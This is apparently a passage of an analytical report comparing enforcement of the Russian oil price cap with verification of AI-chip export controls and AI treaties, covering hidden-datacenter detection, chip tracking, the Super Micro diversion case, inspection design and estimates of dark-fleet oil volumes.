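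Newer chips weaken this test because they do more work per watt. An Nvidia server with eight B200 chips, the generation after the H100, draws 14.3 kW and does the work of about 18 H100s, so servers equal to 100,000 H100s need about 79 MW. With the most efficient liquid-cooled design that Parshall considers, they need about 66 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site now has the computing power of 199,000 H100s on 237 MW of IT power, partly from older chips, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At the 2028 ratio, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need 44 MW. A treaty that flagged sites by power use would have to lower its threshold every year or two, and far more factories draw 44 MW than 150 MW.

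### What outsiders have found

Epoch AI runs the largest public search for AI datacenters. Its *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that Epoch's map covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because nobody knows the world total precisely.

Epoch AI's researchers made most of these discoveries by starting from company announcements, news, social media posts and other databases, then looking for the site in images. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, they searched pictures of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon datacenter they already knew in Indiana. They found other sites by chance, such as the unrecorded Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across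 while looking for a Meta site in the same business park in New Albany, Ohio. The Meta site was harder to measure because it combines tents, rented space and conventional buildings. The researchers had to use land-use maps, gas-turbine permits and images of cooling units, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes.

Outsiders can measure Chinese sites as well. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's datacenter at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI datacenter. But China has many candidate sites to check. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, counts 633 large and very large datacenters there in 2023, a year into a state programme that moves computing to the country's west. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider, a company that sells intelligence on China, refers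 to a network of more than 250 AI datacenters. An undeclared site in western China would not stand out the way a tanker with no AIS signal does, because many lawful datacenters nearby would look like it.

None of the sites on Epoch AI's map was built to escape notice, so the 46% is not a detection rate for hidden datacenters. The missing 54% doesn't measure concealment either, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, mostly includes only those that opened in 2024 or later, and says it may miss many under 100 MW.

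### Chips that nobody can place

The chance of finding a covert project depends partly on how many chips it could collect. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million, or 5%, unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

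The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the group's proposed deal between the United States and China would find most existing chips in giant datacenters and the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. If the total is 20.2 million, about 300,000 would still be missing. In their 2026 summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that the group thinks a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with declared projects.

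The two estimates differ mainly because the second assumes that both governments open their records and audit each other. Without Chinese cooperation, smuggled chips alone could exceed 1.5% of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Many of those chips probably sit in commercial datacenters that China could declare if it signed an agreement, but nobody outside China knows how many. The AI Futures Project's own *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains. All of these figures are amounts or shares of chips, and converting them into a probability of finding a particular site would require a search method tested against deliberate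 hiding.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends putting more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for undeclared datacenters. Few companies make advanced chips, and a search for datacenters may fail. Tracking from the factory works best for chips not yet made, since those already in circulation still have to be found.

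### How small a site can be before it disappears

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the outward signs fade as a site shrinks.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
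| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

The largest of the three datacenters, with 10,000 H100s, stands out because it has a lot of cooling equipment for its size. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The smallest datacenter fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

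Joshua Clymer's program for recognising datacenters in satellite pictures found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. This is one open-source project with a small sample, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may well do better. Because this threshold is measured in power, more computing fits below it with each new generation of chips. At the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, 10 MW would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

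These results are for sites that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

### Under the sea

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is the most thorough study of a single hiding place. It examines whether a state could train a leading AI model using 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, and how anyone would notice.

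Existing underwater datacenters are much smaller than a large AI cluster. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. They used 240 kW and had no AI chips. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial pods off Hainan with about 400 servers each. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW. Housing it under water would take 75 to 100 pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Nobody has verifiably put a pod of that size under water.

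Power and cooling are manageable, since submarine cables already carry gigawatts and cold seawater removes heat better than chillers do. The network between the chips is harder to build. Copper links reach only about three metres and the usual optical ones about fifty, so the racks would have to stand very close together.

Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a cluster in sealed pods. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a fibre, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod. Spare links and chips could make some repairs unnecessary. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state could hide a cluster this way,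 with heavy costs and delays, and only if it valued secrecy over efficiency.

They then calculated what the site would give away. The first calculation is for heat:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

In one estimate, a cluster 100 metres wide releases 200 MW of heat, which mixes through ten metres of water. A current of 0.17 metres a second would keep the temperature rise to 0.3°C, within the natural variation of the sea surface, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a sheltered lake, 150 MW would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. Satellites with the right infrared channels for measuring sea temperature have coarse pixels, while HotSat-2 has sharper images but lacks those channels. Thermal images would therefore probably miss a site on an open coast,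 though they make sheltered water a poor place to hide one.

Sound carries further. The pods' transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues put the whole cluster at 127 to 147 decibels one metre away, on the underwater scale. For comparison, an offshore wind turbine is about 156. In shallow water they take the loss over distance as

loss in decibels = 15 × log₁₀(distance in metres)

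A listener needs about 75 decibels to pick out the hum above the noise of shipping, so the signal can lose 52 to 72 decibels before it reaches the listener. This gives a detection range of 3 to 60 km. The formula behind that range understates losses over long distances in shallow water, so the final estimate is 5 to 20 km. The source level is uncertain by 15 decibels either way.

A coastal state's territorial waters extend 22 km from shore, so a foreign navy would probably have to place its sensors inside them. A hum would also be weak evidence of a datacenter, because ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same tone. Confirming a datacenter would take something like an underwater drone that maps the seabed with sonar, and the coastal state could easily detect its launch or recovery.

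Radar can't detect the pods once they are in place, because radar pulses don't penetrate seawater. Ordinary photographs can't show anything 30 metres down either.

Teague and colleagues think the best time to detect an underwater site is during construction or maintenance. Around 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. These ships broadcast their positions on AIS, and analysts could detect any that stop broadcasting by comparing AIS data with radar images, as they do for tankers. The pods would come from the perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide that can build pressure vessels, which satellites can also monitor.

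The tanker record suggests that tracking cable ships would work better than tracking the shadow fleet. Thirty ships are few enough for analysts to follow each one, and a gap in a cable ship's signal near a coast with no declared project would be worth investigating. This is an inference, however. A cable laid for a wind farm also looks much like one laid for a datacenter, and tracking would miss any cable laid before the agreement. Satellite photographs of the shore end might help, although the study doesn't assess them. A cable that delivers 150 MW has to start at a substation or power plant on land, which satellites can photograph.

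Teague and colleagues rank the seabed as the hardest to use of three hiding places for a datacenter. A mine or excavated cavern is easier because technicians can reach the machines and the builders can pass the digging off as mining or civil works. A building disguised as an ordinary industrial site is easier still, because equipment arrives in normal shipments and staff can come and go without raising suspicion. Once running, though, datacenters in either of these places may be easier to find than one on the seabed.

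The ranking seems right, but it rests on judgement, since calculations were done only for the underwater site. An underground site would still need to get rid of 150 MW or more of heat, and Wasil and colleagues note that a state might pump it into a large body of water. Vibration sensors can help confirm a buried site, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that they have to be placed nearby, so they can't be used to search a whole country. The disguised factory is probably the most important case, and there is the least public evidence about it.

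### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also avoid building a large site. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every batch of data, so companies put them in one building. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips, or island, trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that a later version from Google DeepMind needed about a hundredth of the network capacity for similar quality. The tests used models with billions of parameters, which is small by current standards. Each island must also hold the whole model in its chips' memory, which limits the model's size.

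A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let clusters of up to about 16 H100-equivalents go unregistered. Parshall calculates that finishing a training run of 10^27 operations within two years takes about 20,000 H100s. At a single site they would draw 32 MW, and a facility that size is easy to see from space. Split into clusters of 16, they would need at least 1,250 sites, each invisible to a satellite.

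Parshall looks for undeclared datacenters by their electricity use. An H100 server averages about 1 kW per chip, and cooling adds around 60%, so a cluster of 16 chips uses about 26 kW, as much as twenty American homes. That much use would stand out in an ordinary home. Sacramento's utility has told the police about customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW.

A business could hide an island's total power use more easily than its steady load. About 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, but most of them use far less at night, while an island runs around the clock. Parshall found that only six of 796 metered buildings averaging more than 50 kW kept their average use above 90% of their peak in a typical month. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a steady load of 100 kW would still go unnoticed among shops with refrigeration, telecom sites and other businesses that never close.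 Parshall's measurements suggest that such steady customers are rarer than this argument implies, though the buildings were a convenience sample.

The most practical evidence comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year in the early 2010s. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and searched where the totals didn't match. It cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kW, the same as a 16-chip island. But the totals didn't match because the growers were stealing power, so this method would not detect an operator who pays for its electricity.

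The harder case is an island that shares a meter with a factory or office. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much as the island, which means an average of 128 kW or more. Grid data can't single out such a site, so inspectors would have to visit a sample of possible hosts. The number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one island is roughly

visits = possible hosts × (1 − 0.05^(1/number of islands))

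If 1,250 islands were scattered at random among all 943,000 buildings, about 2,300 visits would be enough. With 125 islands, it would take about 22,000. These illustrative figures assume that inspectors recognise an island when they walk past it. Splitting a project across more, smaller sites makes each one harder to spot but raises the chance that a random visit finds one. Parshall considers several island sizes and types of host, and finds that in many cases the task is comparable to the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections that the US safety agency OSHA makes each year.

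Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own electricity, and uses American buildings and measurements from one university campus, not from a utility's network. The method also needs the utility's cooperation. Where the state owns the grid, the party under inspection would supply the meter readings, so inspectors would need to install and read their own meters to have an independent check.

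## Documents, inspections and court cases

Satellite images and meter readings don't show the price of a cargo or the buyer of a server, so investigators look for this information in contracts, ship registers, insurance certificates and end-use statements. Governments rely on these documents in both trades because somebody has to sign them and can be prosecuted for lying, but the people who write them often have the most to gain from a lie.

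### How a price-cap attestation travels

Suppose a Russian producer sells a cargo to a trader in Dubai, who resells it at sea to a second trader, who sells it to an Indian refiner. The price cap applies to every sale before the oil lands. If a Western firm owns or insures the tanker, the trader who hires the ship signs a price-cap attestation for the shipowner, who passes it on to the insurer. Only the trader has seen an invoice, so if the trader lied, the shipowner and insurer are relying on the same false statement. Even the invoice is weak evidence when the same people control the buyer and the seller, because they can write any price they like and settle the difference through other payments.

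The coalition lets shipowners and insurers rely on these statements because neither takes part in the sale. An insurer typically covers a ship for a year, during which the ship may carry cargoes for several customers. If insurers were liable for prices they couldn't see, they would probably refuse Russian cargoes, so the coalition created the safe harbor to keep the oil moving. In practice, the paperwork may not show whether an insurer was careful.

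Proving that a price was false usually takes the contract or the payment record, which the traders hold. The US Treasury made such an accusation in October 2023, when it sanctioned the owners of two tankers, the Yasa Golden Bosphorus and the SCF Primorye. It said the ships had used coalition services while carrying Russian crude priced above 80 and 75 dollars a barrel, when the cap was 60. Sweden and Finland have since complained that falsified documents are spreading, but this is hard to test because a false price that nobody challenges leaves no public record.

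Anyone can make a rougher check against the market price. If Urals trades at 65 dollars a barrel, a seller who really accepts 44.10 gives up about 14.6 million dollars on a 700,000-barrel cargo. An insurer who receives such statements month after month has reason to doubt them without seeing a contract. The temptation to lie probably grew in the autumn of 2026. Wickenden found that Russia's revenue from crude exports rose 19% between September and October while the volume rose 6%. Each barrel therefore earned about 12% more in euros, while the European cap didn't change.

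### Shell owners and false flags

Finding out who owns a tanker is often no easier than finding out what its cargo cost. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes opaque and complex ownership as common throughout the shipping industry. A shell company alone is therefore weak evidence of sanctions evasion. Investigators need to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls the ship and takes the profit.

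The obvious place to ask about a ship is its flag registry, which records the ship under a country's name. International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but many countries run open registries, which accept ships from anywhere. RUSI found that these often fail to verify the beneficial owner, the ship's history or its insurance. When Liberia removed tankers belonging to the Russian state company Sovcomflot, Gabon quickly took them in. Intershipping Services, a private company in the United Arab Emirates, ran Gabon's register. Britain and the EU sanctioned the company in July 2025. Private operators presumably earn fees from each ship they admit, which gives them a reason to ask few questions.

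Some ships skip registration and fly a false flag, claiming a country whose registry has no record of them. RUSI cites a study by the shipping-data company Windward in which nearly 40% of Iranian-linked tankers did this. A coastguard can easily expose the lie by asking the registry, a third party that holds the evidence. Estonia detained the tanker Kiwala in April 2025 after it claimed a Djibouti registration that, according to Estonian authorities, didn't exist. Estonia could then treat the ship as stateless, which meant it had no right to freedom of navigation.

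False flags have since become much rarer. Wickenden, of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), counted 112 falsely flagged tankers in the shadow fleet at the end of October 2025 and 40 a year later. Those 40 carried only 3% of the Russian oil that the shadow fleet delivered in October 2026. Over the same year the number of shadow tankers under the Russian flag rose by 42, so some ships probably swapped a forged registration for a genuine Russian one, although the totals can't show which. The 64% fall in false flags is a real improvement in the paperwork but poor evidence that evasion fell, since sanctioned shadow tankers still carried most of Russia's seaborne oil.

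Insurance papers have similar problems. RUSI describes Ro Marine, a sham insurer in Norway that issued cover with no money or regulatory approval behind it, which would leave a coastal state to pay for any oil spill. Britain began asking passing tankers for proof of insurance, which they can decline to give, and had challenged 343 of them by July 2025, about 40 a month. In August 2025 observers found the sanctioned tanker Blue off Ireland under a false Benin flag, and RUSI reports that it was assumed to be avoiding the English Channel checks. If so, even voluntary checks led the operator to take a longer route.

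Registries can improve under pressure. Panama has struck off more than 650 ships since 2019, but smaller registries such as those of Comoros, Gambia and Sierra Leone have taken in ships that others expelled. Only 13 registries belong to a compact for sharing information about such ships. RUSI wants the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that assesses countries' defences against money laundering, to grade flag registries as well. A bad grade would embarrass a government in front of banks and investors. However, the task force's standards on sanctions cover UN measures against weapons programmes, and the oil price cap isn't a UN measure, so the task force couldn't mark a country down for ignoring the cap itself. Stricter registries would still hinder Russian tankers.

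### What a chip seller has to know

Like a price-cap attestation, an end-use statement is weak because the buyer writes it. But American export rules put more of a burden on the seller. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. That would reward firms for staying ignorant, so the Commerce Department's guidance adds that a warning sign in an order creates a duty to inquire. It also forbids exporters to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

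A seller's ordinary business records may give it only a vague idea of where its products are. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026), an opinion article, cites Nvidia's own filings. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia booked 23.7 billion dollars, or 18% of its revenue, to customers billed in Singapore, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices. The explanation is plausible and the figures don't show diversion, but they do show that an invoice address is a poor guide to where a chip went.

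When exporters check a customer, they usually collect its name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and accounts, and sometimes compare these with a local business register. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose also collecting the names of the directors, the beneficial owners and their shareholdings, and the address of the datacenter. The exporter would then screen all of this information against government lists of restricted parties, using commercial software that traces corporate links. Accredited auditors would review the checks, and a government database would compare them with licences and shipping records to find large customers on whom nobody had filed a report.

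Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as moderately effective and a simple review of export documents as weak. They also consider comparing a customer's stated use of the chips with its line of business. Janford Realtor, the Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, would have failed that test on its first order. A better-prepared front company would pass, since its founders can register any line of business.

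### The Super Micro case

Customer checks also depend on the seller's staff wanting accurate answers. Super Micro Computer, an American company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert its servers to China. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) points out that the company is not a defendant.

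The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at an unnamed Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The document also alleges that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that servers worth at least $510 million went to China in roughly three weeks of spring 2025.

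Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had room for all the servers. Fortune (2026) quoted the view that the compliance function apparently hadn't detected the scheme. If the indictment is right, compliance failed instead because senior people who wanted the sales could get around staff who had doubts.

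Prosecutors say that the defendants then staged the evidence. When Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, a rented warehouse contained non-working replicas of its servers. The Justice Department says the scheme used thousands of replicas. Some of the same replicas reappeared at a Commerce Department inspection in December. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked them, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and put them back in the manufacturer's boxes. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on the indictment, add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

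A serial-number sticker identifies hardware just as a broadcast identification number identifies a tanker, and both are easy to copy. But a disguised tanker is still a tanker, while the replicas only had to look right from the outside. Inspectors who compared the stickers with a list would have found nothing wrong.

The leases would have been easier to check than the boxes. Assuming a price of $400,000 per server, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers. Running them all would take 64 to 89 MW before cooling, based on the power ratings of Nvidia's H100 and B200 servers. Company-1 would have needed a very large datacenter or several medium-sized ones, and analysts can check a known address for cooling units and a substation. An auditor could also have asked why a customer would leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of fast-ageing hardware in boxes.

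The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first exposed the scheme. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, about two years after Company-1 began buying and ten months after the busiest three weeks. Surveillance cameras filmed the relabelling only three months before the indictment.

Sun admitted part of this account when he pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei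 Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. The claims against Liaw and Chang remain unproven despite Sun's plea.

International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) reported on 8 December that the department had added allegations about Megaspeed to the case. Megaspeed, a Singapore company spun off from a Chinese state-owned cloud business, had imported more than $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, according to a March letter to the Commerce Secretary published by the U.S. Senate (2026).

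### Two Californian cases

In August 2025, Los Angeles prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in the ALX Solutions case over alleged exports through Singapore and Malaysia between October 2022 and July 2025. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through the same two countries with false end-user paperwork.

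Rajaraman and colleagues write that investigators reconstructed both schemes from shipping and payment records months or years after the event, without any signal from the chips. In the first case, almost three years passed between the earliest alleged export and the charges. The Earthmade servers reportedly included the RTX 5090, a gaming chip that went on sale in January 2025, so at least some of those shipments were less than two years old at the time of the arrest.

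| Case | Alleged conduct | Charges or arrest | What exposed it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | Shipping and payment records | Allegations; Rajaraman and colleagues report no verdict |
| Super Micro | 2024 to 2025 | March 2026 | First lead not public; cameras filmed the relabelling | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive when charged |
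| Earthmade | Partly 2025 or later | October 2026 | Shipping and payment records | Allegations; Rajaraman and colleagues report no verdict |

Payment records were useful because a false end-user still has to get the money from somewhere. A smuggler can print a new label in minutes, but hiding the source of 300 million dollars requires banks, which keep their own records. Financial evidence is therefore closer to an independent check than any document the buyer signs.

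### How far to trust the court record

Prosecutors can obtain evidence that satellites and timing tests cannot, such as private messages, bank transfers and testimony from participants. They can name individuals and explain their motives. In the Super Micro case the motive is fairly clear, since The Wire China (2026) reported that the front company supplied one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. Prosecutors must also prove their account beyond reasonable doubt, a much stricter standard than an analyst's report has to meet, though the claims in an indictment have not yet met it.

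Court cases are a bad sample of smuggling because they record only people who got caught. The March letter quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, as fearing that the smuggling it catches is "just the tip of the iceberg". The letter's signatories, Senator Cotton and Representative Huizenga, sponsor the Chip Security Act and picked examples that support it, and Kessler's agency was short of money. Their incentives are a reason for caution about how much smuggling goes undetected, but any that does will be missing from court records.

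The sample also leans towards schemes that involve people or companies in the United States. Local investigations can add to it. In early 2025, Singapore's authorities raided more than 20 sites and charged three people with disguising the destination of chips officially bound for Malaysia. Where a government has no interest in investigating, a distributor can divert chips for years without appearing in any court file.

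Court records also lag behind current smuggling methods. If a case takes two or three years to reach court, the indictments of 2026 mostly describe the methods of 2023 to 2025, and smugglers can read those indictments. When smugglers fool an inspector, the inspection is recorded as clean. If nobody had caught the Super Micro replicas, the December visit would have counted as evidence that Company-1 still had its servers. Estimates of total smuggling therefore have to start from other evidence, such as trade data.

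### Making an inspection hard to stage

In the Super Micro case, the inspected side allegedly chose the building, the boxes and some of the people present. Avellar and Grunewald recommend measures intended to take those choices away. The company would give inspectors the names and credentials of its representatives before the visit, and the inspectors would check them at the door. They would also examine stickers for tampering and test whether a machine works.

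The best test is to switch on a machine and make its chip prove its identity. An inspector picks a server at random, has it powered on, and sends the chip the same kind of random challenge that a landmark server would. A replica has no chip and no key, so it would fail however it was labelled. Because this test takes time, Avellar and Grunewald would use serial numbers as a first screen and cryptographic attestation as confirmation. A warehouse may have nowhere to plug the servers in, so inspectors would have to insist on moving a few boxes to a suitable site and keep them in view on the way.

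Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site. BIS has export filings, but these show the total ever shipped to a customer, not what remains on site. Existing record-keeping rules require inventory logs only from a small class of pre-approved datacenter operators, who must also report twice a year. Even without a list, an inspector may notice that a building is much too small for the chips its owner bought.

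Visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald also propose inspections by video. One version uses fixed cameras, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material. In the other, an employee walks through the datacenter with a camera while an auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack, show a random sample of serial numbers, or hold up a code the auditor has just read out.

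Unpredictable requests make it hard to pass off a recording as live, and somewhat harder to generate a false video in real time. Other safeguards include a camera that signs its footage with its own key, and a layout in which every fixed camera is visible to another. A correct response shows that the video is live, but not that the room is in Malaysia, because a real datacenter in China could answer the same requests. Location data from the camera helps, though a determined cheat might forge it. Timing the chips' replies to a landmark server would be a useful second check. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective and visits as highly effective.

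BIS is short of staff for inspections, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it start accrediting private auditors. The allegation about a "friendly" auditor shows the risk of letting sellers pick and pay their auditors, who then have a reason to avoid awkward findings. One inference from the case is that BIS would do better to assign auditors itself, although this would take up some of the staff time that private auditors are supposed to save.

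### Recalling chips at random

Under Avellar and Grunewald's other proposal, BIS would draw serial numbers at random from the proposed chip registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine each chip and return it. A late or missing chip would trigger an investigation.

The burden on honest owners looks small. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, so datacenters already know how to swap chips. BIS could lend a replacement while it held the original. Embassies would have more to do, since they would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

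A small random sample can test a very large stock of chips. If a given share of the chips is missing,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of checks)

If 5% of the chips are missing, each check has a 95% chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that all 60 checks do so is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the inspector finds at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

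| Share missing | Missing from a stock of 100,000 | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 6% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 99.8% | 29 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching wholesale diversion, like that alleged against Company-1, but poor at catching an owner who loses a few chips at a time. If many owners each lose a thousand chips, the total is large.

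Honest mistakes can also cause mismatches. If technicians replace 0.45% of chips in a year and nobody updates the registry, 60 checks will turn up at least one mismatch at about 24% of honest sites. Requiring two mismatches before raising an alarm would cut that to about 3%, but it would also lower the chance of catching an owner with 5% of chips missing from 95% to 81%. A better approach is to make owners report replacements promptly and to treat a single mismatch as a reason to check more chips.

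All of these figures assume that a cheat can't pass off something else as a missing chip. If convincing stand-ins exist for nine out of ten missing chips, the effective share missing falls from 5% to 0.5%, and 60 checks find a missing chip only 26% of the time. If every missing chip has a stand-in, which the Super Micro replicas were meant to provide, an inspector who only reads stickers has no chance of finding one missing. A recalled chip should therefore have to sign a random number at the embassy before it counts as found.

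The deadline matters for the same reason, and 24 hours is safer than 48. If 5% of an owner's chips are missing and 60 are recalled, the owner would on average have to bring back only three from abroad, and a direct flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, whose records help show where the parcel started, but an owner who got a chip back in time could hand it to the courier locally. A front company would also have to persuade its Chinese customer to remove a chip from a working server and send it back, which the customer has little reason to do.

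## How much escapes, and what enforcement has changed

Random recalls would let BIS measure the share of chips that have gone missing, a figure that neither the chip trade nor the oil trade has today. Without a random sample, analysts extrapolate from ships that looked suspicious or smugglers who got caught, and their totals can differ by a factor of four or more.

### Two figures for hidden oil

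Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used a clustering program to sort crude tankers into "dark" and "white". They estimate that dark ships carried 9.3 million tonnes of crude a month from Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Russia between 2017 and 2023, which they describe as nearly half of the world's seaborne crude exports. *The turning tides* (Subasic, Ampatzidis and Li, 2025), a report by the cargo-tracking company Kpler, puts the shadow fleet's cargo at roughly 3,733 million barrels in 2025, which it calls 6–7% of global crude flows.

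A tonne of crude is about 7.33 barrels, so the two volumes in barrels a day are:

clustering study = 9.3 million × 12 × 7.33 ÷ 365 = 2.2 million

Kpler = 3,733 million ÷ 365 = 10.2 million

The study that reports the much larger share has the much smaller volume. Dividing both by the same official figure shows what went wrong.

Seaborne trade in crude alone was about 45 million barrels a day in 2023, an estimate based on figures from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) puts all seaborne trade at 12,720 million tonnes in 2024, up 2.2% from 2023. Crude made up 18% of seaborne freight in 2023, according to UNCTAD, or about 2,240 million tonnes. Ship-tracking data gives a similar level of 46 million barrels a day before the Iran war. Maritime Professional's *Global Seaborne Crude Shipments Drop 16% Since Start of the Iran War* (2026)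 reports shipments of 38.4 million barrels a day after the war began, 7.6 million fewer than in the first nine weeks of the year. For crude and refined products together, EIA (2026), the US government's energy statistics agency, gives 79.8 million barrels a day in the first half of 2025.

| | Clustering study, 2017–2023 | Kpler, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, barrels a day | 2.2 million | 10.2 million |
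| Published share | "Nearly half" | 6–7% |
| World total that the published share implies | 4.5 million | 146 to 170 million |
| Share of seaborne crude (45 million) | 5% | 23% |
| Share of all seaborne oil (79.8 million) | 3% | 13% |

Neither published share is consistent with the volume it is based on. At the reported volume, dark ships would carry "nearly half" of seaborne crude only if that trade were about a tenth of its real size. The clustering study took its seaborne total from UN Comtrade, a database of trade statistics that governments submit, and used the same database to calculate that dark ships carried 7% of all crude exports, including those not sent by sea. Together, the two percentages imply that only about 14% of crude exports travel by sea, but the paper's introduction gives the share as over three quarters. The most likely explanation is that many countries don't tell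 Comtrade how their exports travelled, so its seaborne total covers only the few that do. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

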